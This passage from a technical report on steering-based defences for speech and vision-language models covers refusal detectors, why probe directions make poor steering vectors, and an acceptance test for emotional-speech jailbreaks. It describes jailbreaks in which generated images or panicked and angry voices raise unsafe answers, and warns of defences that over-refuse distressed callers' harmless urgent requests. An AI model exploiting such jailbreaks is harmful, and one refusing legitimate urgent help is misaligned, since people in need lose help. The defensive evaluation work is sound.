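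In LLaVA, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, an image-based test, and 0.868 on XSTest. Differences in format may have raised the MM-SafetyBench score, because the safe examples came from a general test of visual skills and many of the unsafe ones contained written text or generated pictures. XSTest's safe and unsafe questions are more alike, so the lower score is probably a better guide to how well the detector recognises harm.

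The researchers didn't test speech, where the word list would be a problem because it includes "sorry", "sadly", "unfortunately" and "alarm", which also suit a sympathetic answer. One of the six unsafe prompts also uses urgency to pressure the model, while none of the safe ones do. Both choices could make the detector more likely to flag harmless requests from distressed users.

HiddenDetect reports that the refusal signal was weaker and peaked at a later layer for jailbreaks with generated images than for direct requests. A steering trigger that reads a single middle layer, chosen using direct requests, could therefore miss the signal in these jailbreaks.

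### Why an accurate probe can give a useless vector

A probe's weights may not work well as a steering vector, because they reflect whatever separates two groups most reliably, even if later layers don't use it.

Suppose harmful activations differ from harmless ones by 1 on the first coordinate and by 4 on the second. The first coordinate hardly varies within each group (a standard deviation of 0.1), while the second varies a lot (a standard deviation of 4). If the coordinates vary independently, the best linear probe weights each difference by the inverse of its variance:

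w = (1 / 0.1², 4 / 4²) = (100, 0.25)

The probe makes virtually no mistakes because it relies almost entirely on the first coordinate, where the groups are ten standard deviations apart. But later layers might use only the second coordinate to refuse. Pushing an activation one unit along the probe's direction, w, changes that coordinate by 0.0025, while pushing it one unit along the difference between the averages, (1, 4), changes it by 0.97, almost 400 times as much.

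Real models show the same problem. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found that directions that detected harm almost perfectly in vision-language models didn't necessarily control refusal. In *EmoRSS*, steering with the probe direction was only slightly more effective than steering with a random one. A developer can still use such a probe to decide when to steer, as long as a separate vector does the steering. AEGIS works this way, using a probe-like gate in a middle layer to decide when to steer and separately trained adapters in later layers to do the steering.

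### An acceptance test for emotional speech

Before relying on any of these methods, a developer should fit the steering vector, layers, strength and any threshold on neutral voices. The developer should then test the method on requests, emotions and speakers that were not used in the fitting.

The undefended model must first have a problem to fix, and in SARSteer's laughter test it did not. Qwen2-Audio with Qian and Li's panicked voice or MiniCPM-o-2.6 with high-intensity anger would be better starting points, because earlier tests found large effects in both cases. The developer would then compare the model with and without the defence on several kinds of recording.

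| Recordings | What an effective defence should achieve |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a calm voice | At least as many refusals as before |
| Harmful requests in new emotional voices | About as many refusals as in a calm voice |
| Harmless requests in the same voices | No increase in refusals |
| Distressed callers with urgent harmless requests | Practical help as well as any sympathy |
| Questions about the speaker's tone | No loss of accuracy |

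The urgent requests matter because they combine everything likely to cause a false alarm. A parent locked out with a toddler inside may sound panicked and ask how to get into a house quickly, in nearly the same words a burglar would use. The test should also include callers who need to shut off a leaking gas pipe or find out whether something a child swallowed is poisonous. Judges should read the full answers to catch replies that offer only sympathy.

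For harmful requests, the developer can calculate how much of the damage from emotion the defence repairs:

share repaired = [unsafe(panicked) − unsafe(panicked, defended)] / [unsafe(panicked) − unsafe(calm)]

Qian and Li counted 38 unsafe answers for panicked speech and 4 for neutral speech. A defence that reduced the 38 to 12 would remove 26 of the 34 extra unsafe answers, or 76 percent. The developer should report this percentage for each emotion, since an average could hide an emotion for which the defence fails. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether the improvement depends on the chosen direction.

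If a system steers only when a trigger score exceeds a threshold, its developer needs to know the false alarm rate for each emotion at that threshold, as well as the area under the ROC curve. Suppose 5 percent of calm harmless requests exceed the threshold, and their scores follow a bell curve. If panic raises every score by one standard deviation, about 26 percent of panicked harmless requests will exceed it. The area under the curve for panicked requests alone would be the same as for calm ones, because the scores of harmful requests would rise by the same amount.

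The group of distressed callers has to be fairly large, because a model that refuses none of 50 of their requests could still have a true refusal rate of about 6 percent. With no refusals among 300, the upper limit is about 1 percent.

Some of the recordings should come from people. *AudioGuard* (2026) points out that converting written prompts to synthetic speech does little to test dangers specific to audio. Varied emotional delivery makes synthetic speech more useful, but the research on pain suggests that acted or synthetic panic may still differ from real panic.

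The questions about tone check that the defence doesn't work by removing the model's ability to recognise emotion. MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article about SPIRIT from the researchers' university, recommends testing paralinguistic tasks alongside speech recognition and chat for a similar reason. A model that can no longer detect panic in a voice might refuse harmful requests consistently, but it would be worse at recognising a caller who needs urgent help.

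If a defence fails, the developer can add harmless emotional speech to the fitting data and test it again. The second test needs emotions and speakers that were not used to repair the defence.
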